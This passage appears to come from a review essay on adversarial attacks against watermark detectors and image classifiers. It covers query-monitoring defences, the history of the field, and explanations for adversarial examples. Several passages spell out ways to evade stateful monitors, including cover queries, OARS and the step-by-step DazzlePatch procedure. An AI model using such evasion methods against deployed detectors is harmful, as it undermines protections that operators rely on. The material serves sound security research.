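A sensitivity attack produces a recognisable pattern of queries. In bisection, the attacker submits blends of two images, and after ten halvings the query's distance from the boundary is less than a thousandth of the distance between those images. In 2014 Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro, Pérez-González and Tondi used such patterns to build "smart" watermark detectors, which keep the ordinary detector and add a metadetector that examines the sequence of queries. If the metadetector recognises an attack, it can block the user or switch to a more complicated detector.

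One of their metadetectors counts queries close to the boundary, and the other looks for queries that lie on a straight line. Three unrelated photographs, each described by thousands of numbers, practically never lie on one. In simulations with 20,000 numbers per signal, three queries were enough to expose a line search, with a false alarm rate of about 10⁻²⁰ and a chance of missing the attack of about 10⁻⁵⁰.

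An attacker who knows about the metadetector can hide a line search among ordinary images. Tondi and colleagues point out that checking every possible group of queries in a batch of only 50 would then take almost 900 years at a million calculations a second. They instead compute the queries' covariance matrix, which records how much each pair has in common. A query that blends two others adds almost no new information, so it pushes the matrix's determinant towards zero. In their experiments, this test reliably exposed attacks that made up very few of the queries in a large batch.

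The attacker can add more ordinary images, but this slows the attack. A bigger problem for the defender is that the theory assumes honest queries are unrelated to each other. A photographer who checks several brightness settings of the same picture also submits points close to a line, because darkening a picture blends it with black.

The operator also has to see all the queries. A company that runs a detector on its own server can do this, but the makers of a copy-protection system can't easily monitor millions of players in people's homes. An attacker could spread the queries over several players.

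### Exchanging defences between the two fields

Quiring and colleagues tested whether a defence from machine learning would work in watermarking. The one-and-a-half-class classifier, which Biggio and colleagues proposed in 2015, combines an ordinary two-class classifier with a model of normal inputs. Quiring and colleagues added such a model to a correlation watermark detector. For each marked image, they made ordinary variations by compressing it, adding or removing noise, and changing its brightness or contrast. The detector measures how far a query is from the three nearest variations and answers at random if the distance is above a limit.

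Without the defence, the Blind Newton attack removed the watermarks from all 50 marked images, each 128 × 128 pixels. With a loose limit on the distance, it removed 6% of them. With a tighter limit, it removed none, and the detector still accepted all the ordinary variations as normal. With an even tighter limit, the detector rejected a few of those variations.

The defence works because the Blind Newton attack starts with strong random noise, so it first reaches the boundary at an image that looks nothing like a normal photograph. But Quiring and colleagues didn't adapt the attack to the defence. An attacker with a rough estimate of the watermark, perhaps from averaging marked images, could cross the boundary much closer to the original. The detector also needs variations of each image it protects, which is practical for a film studio's own catalogue but not for images the defender doesn't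 already have.

In the other direction, they adapted the idea of counting queries near the boundary to protect decision trees, which classify an input through a series of questions about its features. Tramèr and colleagues had copied such trees using bisection to find the limits of every leaf, the group of inputs that end up at the same point in the tree. The defence draws a margin around those limits and calculates the ratio of queries inside the margin to queries outside it. The ratio was at most 0.2 for honest users, and the defence blocked anyone above 0.3.

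Quiring and colleagues also tried attackers who sent 40 cover queries for every real one. These attackers either chose the cover queries at random or drew them from a part of the training data. The table gives the share of leaves that each attacker recovered:

| Data set | Average number of leaves | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, with monitor | Random cover queries | Cover from 10% of training data | Cover from 50% of training data |
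|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 100% | 9% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 100% | 20% | 46% | 50% | 100% |
| College | 18.8 | 100% | 10% | 8% | 29% | 100% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 100% | 20% | 48% | 46% | 100% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 100% | 11% | 11% | 43% | 100% |

With the monitor in place, the original attack recovered at most a fifth of the leaves. Adding random cover queries let attackers copy the smallest tree but didn't help much with some of the larger ones, because the attacker has to keep the ratio low in almost every leaf without knowing where the leaves are. Examples from the training data make this easier, since they are spread over the leaves like honest queries. With a tenth of the data, attackers still recovered less than half of the leaves of the two largest trees, but with 30% they copied both trees completely, and with half they copied every tree.

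Giving random answers to a suspected attacker limited the copying as well as blocking did, and it also wasted the attacker's time because the bisection kept finding false boundaries. Quiring and colleagues stopped these attacks after a million queries.

### Stateful defences for deep networks

A stateful defence examines the sequence of queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed one for image-recognition networks in 2019. The operator stores past queries and flags a new one if it is too similar to earlier ones, since an attacker usually has to submit many slightly different versions of one image. The defence still worked when they tested it against an attacker who disguised the queries with random changes. Blacklight, presented by Li and colleagues in 2022, compares short digital fingerprints of the images, which makes the search for similar queries much faster.

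In 2023 Feng and colleagues broke Blacklight and several similar defences with an attack called OARS, which uses the detector's decision whether to reject a query as another yes-or-no answer to learn from. It first tests how different two queries must be to avoid detection, then adjusts the size of its steps to match. This raised the success rate of standard attacks against the defences of the time from almost zero to almost 100%.

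Papers on three newer defences reported that OARS never succeeded against these defences. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, retested all three and got past each one. The attacker in these tests could see the network's scores.

GWAD, the first of the three, examines the differences between consecutive queries rather than the images themselves. Its developers had limited the total squared change to an image, but Ali and colleagues limited the change to any one value. They used the existing Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. With changes of up to 13 grey levels, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of small test images, and GWAD flagged less than 1% of the queries.

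QPA links similar queries into a graph and looks for suspicious groups. The Square Attack also did well against QPA once it changed 150 squares at a time, succeeding on 59.5% of images in a single run, although QPA flagged about 17% of the queries.

AdvQDet was harder to beat. It uses a neural network trained to recognise altered versions of the same image, and typically detects an attack by the third query. It then returns the same answer as for the most similar earlier image, so the attacker learns nothing new. OARS failed because AdvQDet detected it too early for the attacker to learn anything from the rejections.

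Ali and colleagues therefore designed an attack called DazzlePatch:

1. Cut out the middle of the target image and place it inside the border of an unrelated photograph.
2. Change the middle and submit the combined picture, using a different border for every query.
3. Once the network gets the picture wrong, keep going until it is confident in the wrong answer.
4. Put the target's own border back and check that the answer is still wrong.

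The changing borders make the queries look less alike, so AdvQDet flagged only 41% of them in the first run, compared with 99.7% for the Square Attack. The attacker repeated the attack from new random starting points and allowed larger changes in the later runs. These are the total success rates on 200 images:

| Restarts | Largest change, in grey levels | Square Attack | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch against AdvQDet with random cropping |
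|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 14% | 21% | 11% |
| 9 | 13 | 24.5% | 39% | 21.5% |
| 15 | 18 | 31% | 54% | 35% |
| 21 | 23 | 49% | 75.5% | 49% |

The last column shows the results of combining memory with randomness. Cropping each query at random removes part of the borrowed border, which makes the queries easier to recognise. When the attacker used 5,000 queries instead of 700, averaged over 20 variations at a time and used a smaller patch, success in a single run at the smallest limit rose from 11% to 17%. The combination therefore didn't stop the attack, but it made the attacker use considerably more queries.

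AdvQDet forced attackers to make much larger changes than those made in the watermark attacks. If every value changes by 23 grey levels, the PSNR is only about 21 dB, and people can see the difference.

This protection harms honest users when different images look alike. With its looser similarity threshold, AdvQDet wrongly flagged 99.5% of pictures of 80 km/h speed limit signs as altered versions of pictures from other classes. With a stricter threshold, it still flagged 72.6%. Because AdvQDet returns the stored label of the similar image when it flags a query, a driver-assistance system that used it might report the wrong speed limit.

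Storage also limits how many queries a defence can keep. AdvQDet estimates that keeping 100 queries for each of a million users takes about 95 gigabytes, and QPA clears its records every 24 hours. An attacker can use several accounts, or stop when the defence flags a query and start again after the records are deleted. Monitoring also can't detect an attacker who prepares an adversarial example on a surrogate model and submits it once.

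## Whether this work anticipated adversarial examples in deep networks

Maho and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the watermarking literature already contained all the ingredients of current decision-based attacks. "Anticipated" can mean that the older work came first, that someone who knew it could have predicted the later results, or that it influenced the people who attacked deep networks. The older work could easily have come first without anyone in machine learning reading it.

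The full case for anticipation makes five claims:

1. Attackers of detectors and attackers of deep networks face the same problem.
2. They solve it with the same methods.
3. The attacks on detectors came first.
4. Detectors and deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason.
5. Someone who knew the history of detectors could have foreseen which defences of deep networks would fail.

Dates alone are enough to establish who came first. To predict the later results, someone would also have needed a reason to think deep networks share a watermark detector's weakness. Whether the earlier work influenced the later work depends on who read whose papers.

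### Which attacks came first

Biggio and Roli trace adversarial machine learning to the spam filter attacks of 2004 and 2005, and mention the fake fingers of 2002 as an "even earlier" case. They also point out that the NIPS conference held a workshop on the subject in 2007. They call it a misconception that the subject began in 2014, the date many papers give because Szegedy and colleagues presented their results at a conference that year. In their account, deep learning researchers later rediscovered ideas that were already familiar, such as attacks on surrogates.

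Cox and Linnartz described their watermark attack in 1997, so Biggio and Roli's own starting date is also too late if watermark detectors count. But Biggio and Roli are writing about machine learning, and a correlation detector isn't trained on data. Fake fingers are an odd precedent, because they copy a real finger and don't exploit a mistake in the matcher. Hill climbing would have been a better choice. Adler used it against a face recognition server in 2003, a year before the first spam filter paper, and Biggio and Roli give "hill-climbing attacks" as another name for model inversion. Still, Adler's images didn't have to stay close to an original, so they aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense.

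Individual techniques are easier to date. These are the earliest examples among the attacks and defences described so far, with the addition of a 2008 defence that Biggio and Roli mention:

| Technique | Signal processing | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the boundary from yes-or-no answers | 1997, watermarks | 2005, spam filters; 2017, large deep networks |
| Climbing towards a higher score | 1999, biometrics | 2015, model inversion; 2017, adversarial examples |
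| Randomising the output to hinder attackers | 1998, watermarks | 2008, classifiers in general |
| Watching the sequence of queries | 2014, watermarks | 2017, decision trees; 2019, deep networks |
| Training a surrogate and attacking that | 2018, watermarks | 2013, PDF detectors; 2016, deep networks |

Signal processing researchers were ahead of machine learning researchers on everything except surrogate models and, it seems, training on attacked inputs. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues proposed retraining a spam filter on simulated attacks, a method Biggio and Roli consider not very different from the adversarial training of deep networks.

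### How far the problem and the methods match

Quiring and colleagues formulated removing a watermark and evading a classifier as the same optimisation problem, but they limited the comparison to attackers who can only submit inputs and observe the output. They explain in *Forgotten Siblings* that a white-box attack has no real equivalent in watermarking, because anyone who knows the watermark or has the original image "has already succeeded". With a deep network, an attacker who knows every weight still has a difficult optimisation problem to solve. Machine learning researchers had concentrated on white-box attacks up to 2017, and the earlier work on watermark attacks offered little help with them.

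Watermarking also has no equivalent of poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training data, because a conventional watermark detector is not trained on data.

The methods match most closely for decision-based attacks. HopSkipJump resembles the Blind Newton attack, but the Opt attack, which Cheng and colleagues presented in 2019, resembles it more closely. The Opt attack uses bisection to measure the distance to the decision boundary in a given direction, then changes the direction step by step to shorten that distance. The Blind Newton attack did the same in 2006, but it tested changes to one pixel at a time instead of random changes.

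Both groups could draw on the same mathematics, so the resemblance doesn't mean that one borrowed from the other. In the HopSkipJump paper, Chen and colleagues relate their method to zeroth-order optimisation, which minimises a function using only its values, not its slope. Comesaña and colleagues relied on Newton's method and Armijo's rule, also standard tools of numerical optimisation. Two groups who know these tools and face a detector that returns yes or no may well arrive at similar algorithms.

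Biometrics offers a precedent for a related weakness of deep networks. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues produced images that mean nothing to a person but that networks classify with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise was enough. When they gave 10,000 noise images to a network trained on handwritten digits, it assigned a digit to 98.35% of them with a probability above one half, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%. Adler had already obtained a perfect match in 2005 from images that did not closely resemble the enrolled face, and Une and colleagues had described artificial wolves in 2007.

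### Adversarial signal processing

Some signal processing researchers noticed the overlap between security problems in different fields before the deep network results appeared. In his December 2012 keynote talk, *Adversary-aware signal processing*, Barni (2012) compared watermarking, forensics, biometrics, spam filtering and network security. He complained that these fields hardly interacted and that "same solutions are re-invented again and again". He argued that most of their problems came down to a yes-or-no decision that an attacker wanted to reverse, often with as little distortion as possible.

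Barni told the audience that he had been surprised to learn of adversarial machine learning, a field that had existed since about 2004 and studied very similar problems. He described Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters as famous, but "not in our community".

He also used game theory to restate the difference between robustness and security. A robust detector withstands random errors, and a secure one withstands an attacker who plays the best available strategy.

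In *Coping with the enemy*, Barni and Perez Gonzalez (2013) presented what they described as a first attempt at a unified framework for such problems. It used game theory to analyse watermarking, media forensics, attacks on biometrics and adversarial machine learning. Some of their colleagues adopted the name "adversarial signal processing". *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarial Detection and Applications to Multimedia Forensics* (2016), a thesis, aims for a general theory of how an adversary affects the design of such systems. In a talk titled *Adversarial Signal Processing*, Pérez González (2016) still described research communities that had often worked separately.

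In 2017, Quiring and colleagues also concluded that the watermarking and machine learning communities had worked in parallel and developed similar strategies without noticing. They called their paper a first effort to bring the two together, which is a little unfair to Barni and Pérez-González, whose 2013 paper they cite. But the earlier paper proposed a common theory, whereas Quiring and colleagues moved particular attacks and defences from one field to the other and tested them.

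Barni's talk comes closest to explicitly anticipating adversarial examples. He listed further areas for the theory, including speech recognition and machine vision. A watermarking researcher had therefore publicly suggested studying image recognition as a contest with an attacker a year before Szegedy and colleagues released their paper. His slides don't predict that accurate image classifiers would fail under changes too small to see.

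### Who cited whom

The reference lists of four central papers on adversarial examples show no sign of influence from the older fields:

| Paper | References | On watermarking, biometrics or forensics | On earlier attacks against classifiers (up to 2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | 19 | 0 | 0, apart from Szegedy and colleagues |
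| Brendel and colleagues, 2017 | 29 | 0 | 4, apart from Szegedy and colleagues |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | 42 | 0 | 0, apart from Szegedy and colleagues |

Brendel and colleagues cite four earlier works, by Dalvi, Lowd, Nelson and Biggio and their co-authors. The closest precedent that Szegedy and colleagues name for their method is hard-negative mining, in which computer vision researchers collect the examples a model gets wrong and retrain it on them. Goodfellow and colleagues borrow the word "steganography" but cite nobody who worked on it. In the HopSkipJump paper, Chen and colleagues describe as novel their estimate of the gradient at the decision boundary, and suggest that an operator might detect such attacks by looking for many similar queries in a short time.

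Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, presented query monitoring as a new class of defence against adversarial examples. Watermark researchers had built smart detectors on this principle five years earlier, and Quiring and colleagues had already used one to protect decision trees. The 2019 method differs in its details. It uses a neural network to convert each image into a short list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists, and then measures the average distance from a new query to the nearest earlier ones. Barni and colleagues had instead looked for queries close to the boundary or on a straight line. Quiring and colleagues also list a watermark defence that is closer to the deep learning versions because it uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs similar codes.

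Szegedy and colleagues were trying to find out what networks had learned, so they had no obvious reason to look at work on copy protection. Some of them may still have known of the older work without citing it.

Some researchers moved between the fields, mostly after 2012. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) applied a framework from adversarial machine learning to biometric systems, including attacks that poison the stored data. In *Adversarial Biometric Recognition* (2015), Biggio, Fumera and colleagues used such a framework to review biometric security as a whole. Furon moved from watermarking to work on SurFree, an attack on deep networks. It is one of the few later attacks whose inventors directly credit watermarking researchers. Barni later taught attacks on deep learning to biometrics students. On a slide about the security of deep learning, Barni writes that "everything changed" after the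 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. By then, signal processing researchers were also using ideas from deep learning.

### Whether the vulnerability has the same cause

The claim of a common cause is the hardest to defend. A watermark detector is designed to respond to a faint, secret pattern, W. When the owner adds W to a photograph, the detector's output changes from no to yes, though nobody can see the difference. An attacker who changes it back just as invisibly therefore shows us little new about detectors.

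Unlike a watermark detector, an image classifier sorts pictures by what they show, which an invisible change doesn't alter. Szegedy and colleagues expected an accurate network to tolerate such changes, and they had some reason to. In one test, they added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Calculated changes one sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. A watermark engineer would have recognised this contrast between noise and an attack, but it was surprising that a network trained on visible objects responded to invisible patterns much as a watermark detector does.

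The linear explanation, that many tiny changes add up if they all push the score the same way, covers both cases. But it doesn't explain why training produces weights for which such small changes are enough. The number of inputs can't be the whole reason. Szegedy and colleagues also attacked three linear digit classifiers that took the same 784 pixels as input but were trained with different penalties on large weights. The average change needed to make a classifier fail on every training image rose from 6% of the brightness range with the weakest penalty to 14% with the strongest. Test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

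Gesny and Giboulot's 2026 comparison of watermarks supports the same conclusion. Attackers with full knowledge could remove the two neural watermarks with changes about ten times smaller than those needed for Broken Arrows, an older system whose detector was designed rather than learned. All three systems did much the same job, and the watermarks were embedded at the same strength. The systems differ in other ways, though, so training may not account for the entire gap.

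### Non-robust features

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues offered an explanation of adversarial examples that makes image classifiers look much more like forensic detectors. They argued that photographs contain what they called non-robust features. These are faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, including those people can't see.

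Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f(x) is a feature of image x. Ilyas and colleagues define

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y · f(x + t) over all permitted changes t

A non-robust feature has positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness. The watermark W fits this definition. If we shift and rescale the correlation score so that marked images average +1 and unmarked images average −1, its usefulness is 1. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε grey levels, its robust usefulness is 1 − 2ε, which is negative when ε exceeds half a grey level.

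Tsipras and colleagues showed with a simple model in 2018 that many faint features can outweigh one obvious feature. An image might have one visible feature that indicates the right class 90% of the time, and 10,000 faint measurements that each lean towards the right class by 0.02 standard deviations. The average of the faint measurements gives the right class 97.7% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on them. An attacker who shifts each one by 0.04 standard deviations towards the wrong class reduces that figure to 2.3%. W is about as faint, since it shifts each pixel by one grey level and the pixels have a standard deviation of 50.

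Ilyas and colleagues tested their theory with small colour photographs in ten classes:

1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. Use it to alter each training image slightly, so that the network assigns it to a different class.
3. Relabel the image with that class. A picture of a cat might now carry the label "deer", although it still looks like a cat.
4. Train a new network on the relabelled images only.
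5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly. In a harder version, they changed every class to the next one on the list, so anything the network learned from visible shapes would mislead it. It still classified 43.7% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. These results suggest that the changes did more than exploit a quirk of the first network, since the new one should otherwise have learned nothing useful.

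Forensic traces fit this theory well. The gaps in a JPEG histogram and the regular dependencies left by resampling are real evidence of an image's history, and a forger can remove them without visible damage. A defender of the anticipation claim can therefore reply that forensic researchers had been building detectors on non-robust features for years and knew how easily an attacker could erase them. Work on face matchers also supports the claim, since the matchers accepted Adler's regenerated images even though these didn't look much like the person.

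The reply makes the common cause plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the results for deep networks. Forensic researchers used invisible traces because a good forgery leaves no visible ones. Photographs of cats and cars contain plenty of visible evidence of what they depict, and before 2013 there was little reason to suspect that networks were also relying on patterns that people can't see.

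### Other explanations

Researchers have blamed adversarial examples on many other things, and not all of these apply to a watermark detector.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny, rare pockets scattered among ordinary images like rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, because networks stayed wrong across a wide range of change sizes in the same direction. They also tested whether averaging would remove the quirks of individual networks, but a group of twelve still misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool the whole group.

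In 2016 Tanay and Griffin rejected the linear explanation and attributed adversarial examples to the angle of the decision boundary. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the training images well but still be tilted towards them along a direction in which they hardly vary, so that a small step in that direction crosses it. A correlation detector's boundary lies halfway between marked and unmarked images, exactly perpendicular to the difference between them, without this tilt.

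In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues pointed to the geometry of high-dimensional space. They trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in 500 dimensions. A network could make no errors on millions of random points while errors existed close to nearly every point. A year later Ford and colleagues connected these errors to noise. If a flat boundary causes errors on 1% of noisy copies of an image, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the image. With 262,144 pixels, the noise is typically 512 standard deviations long, so the shortest route to an error is about 220 times shorter than the noise. This is the same geometry as in the watermark example.

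Schmidt and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to a shortage of data. In 2018 they found that, in a simple statistical model, one training example could be enough for an accurate classifier, but a robust one needed a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions. A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, and many small disturbances can add up in one of them. Gorton and Lewis found in 2025 that changing the amount of superposition in small models changed their robustness, and that training for robustness reduced superposition.

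| Explanation | Does it apply to a correlation watermark detector? |
|---|---|
| Many small changes add up | Yes, exactly |
| Rare pockets | No, the detector's answer changes across one flat surface |
| A leaning boundary | No, the boundary is perpendicular to the difference between the classes |
| High-dimensional geometry | Yes |
| Too little training data | No, the owner chooses the pattern |
| Non-robust features | Yes, but by design |
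| Superposition | No, the detector stores only one pattern |

The explanation based on non-robust features probably has the best direct experimental support, but it doesn't account for every adversarial example. In 2019 Nakkiran constructed some that hardly transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such "bugs" exist alongside the features they had described. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained without labels, which suggests that these features depend partly on the training method, not only on the photographs.

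In 2025, Gorton and Lewis still saw no consensus on the basic mechanism. Several of these explanations may be partly right, since faint features, scarce data and high-dimensional geometry can all contribute. The case for a common cause is therefore strong when it rests on how small changes add up across many dimensions, but unsettled when it rests on how training makes networks sensitive.

### Whether the failed defences were predictable

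In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear support vector machine. Their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the classifier's nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and colleagues defeated such classifiers the same year by following the gradient. Since 2006, attackers had been able to use the Blind Newton attack on watermarking to cross curved boundaries without knowing the detector's formula. Attackers can't change PDF files as freely as images, but anyone who knew the watermark attack would have had good reason to doubt that a curved boundary would protect a detector.

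Randomness is a similar case. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues wrote that defenders could easily add random elements to a model to severely impede score-based attacks. Ten years earlier, El Choubassi and Moulin had shown that attackers could get past randomised watermark detectors. According to Quiring and colleagues, watermark researchers believe that randomness and complicated boundaries "mitigate, but do not prevent" attacks.

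The HopSkipJump experiments produced a similar result for deep networks. One of the defences classified many random variations of an image and took a majority vote. The randomness made bisection unstable, so Chen and colleagues made the search less precise. After that, 82% of their attacks on handwritten digits succeeded with 2,000 queries per image and changes of up to 30% of the brightness range.

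The same history would have been a poor guide to how well adversarial training works. Against a network trained that way, only 11% of attacks succeeded within the same limit on changes, even with 50,000 queries. The owner of a correlation watermark has no comparable remedy, because the detector is equally exposed to an attacker who knows the pattern, whichever pattern the owner chooses. Watermark researchers would also have had reason to doubt randomised smoothing, given their experience with randomness, but its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the exact probabilities.

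Even an expert in all these fields could misjudge how an attack would carry over. In his 2012 slides, Barni wrote that blind attacks on biometric systems are "not possible" without access to the match score. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman have since recovered face templates from yes-or-no answers alone.
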